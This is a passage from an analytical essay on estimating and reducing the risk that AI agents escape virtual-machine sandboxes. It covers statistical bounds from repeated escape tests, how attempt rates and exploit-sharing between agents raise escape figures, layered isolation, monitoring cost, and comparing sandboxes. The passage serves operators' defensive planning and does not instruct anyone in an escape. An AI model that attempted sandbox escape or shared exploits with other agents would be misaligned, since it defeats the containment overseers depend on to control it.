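The attempt rate affects the estimate most. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% multiplies every escape figure by about 100, or by more than 1,500 if agents share exploits. Switching to an untested model also multiplies the basic ceiling by 100, but the operator can undo that by running another 300 test attempts. At $700 each, these would cost $210,000, which is a large expense for a small company but not for a large laboratory.

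The attempt rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the tasks as well as the model. A batch of impossible tasks could quickly raise it, which is why Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that every exercise has a solution.

At the low attempt rate, bypasses outnumber escapes in every row except the one for an untested model. In those cases, an operator would gain more from auditing its sandboxes than from buying a stronger hypervisor.

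### Should operators use a number at all?

There is a reasonable case for discarding the table. By Herley's argument, no run of failed attacks can show that a system is secure. "At most 0.1 escapes a month" summarizes 300 tests and several assumptions, but people will read it as a property of the VM. They will also quote it without the conditions, especially if it supports what they already wanted to do. Stating the conditions helps only if they are precise. Herley gives "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of wording so vague that nobody can show the condition has been met, and "for a similar model" would be about as vague.

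The alternative is to design as if the boundary will fail. OpenAI says it has arranged its research networks so that compromising one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Anthropic concluded from its incidents that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. An operator who follows this rule takes the same precautions whether the ceiling is 0.1 or 10, so the estimate seems to make no difference.

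This is a sensible rule for a laboratory testing its most capable model, since a single escape could do more damage than all the precautions would cost. But it doesn't settle which precautions to choose. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. An operator with a fixed budget might spend the same money on a second layer of isolation or on faster patching, and choosing among these implies a judgment about which would prevent more harm. Even the value of a second layer depends on a failure rate. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, and up to 10% of the time if one flaw can break both.

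Herley is closer to this reply than to the case against numbers. He complains through much of the paper that untestable claims leave defenders unable to rank their measures, and he cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most. He also calls probabilistic methods "very useful in practice" once we assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources. His partial remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that the claim fails if no difference appears. A directed test of two sandboxes meets that standard.

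Comparing sandboxes also takes less information than estimating absolute escape rates. Suppose a model escapes from one sandbox in 30 of 300 attempts and from another in 6 of 300, with the same budget. An attempt is about five times as likely to succeed in the first sandbox as in the second, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 12 times. The operator can choose the second without knowing how often agents try to escape, as long as the sandbox's design doesn't affect how often they try.

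This kind of evidence is only starting to appear for ordinary VMs versus microVMs. Dinaburg's results favour microVMs, but the two targets may not have received equal effort.

If the model escapes neither sandbox, the test can't show which is more reliable. The operator could raise the budget until the model escapes one, or count partial successes, as Google's kvmCTF does when it pays for reading a host's memory.

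Security researchers have no agreed standard for settling such disputes. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in their field. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should. On that view, researchers would use an estimate until an attack refuted it.

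A successful exploit should count for much more than one extra data point. If the operator's first 300 attempts fail and the 301st succeeds, the usual formula raises the upper bound only from 1% to about 1.6%. But a working exploit now exists, and any agent that has it may succeed nearly every time until the operator installs a fix. The operator should discard the old bound immediately and restart the count from zero after the fix.
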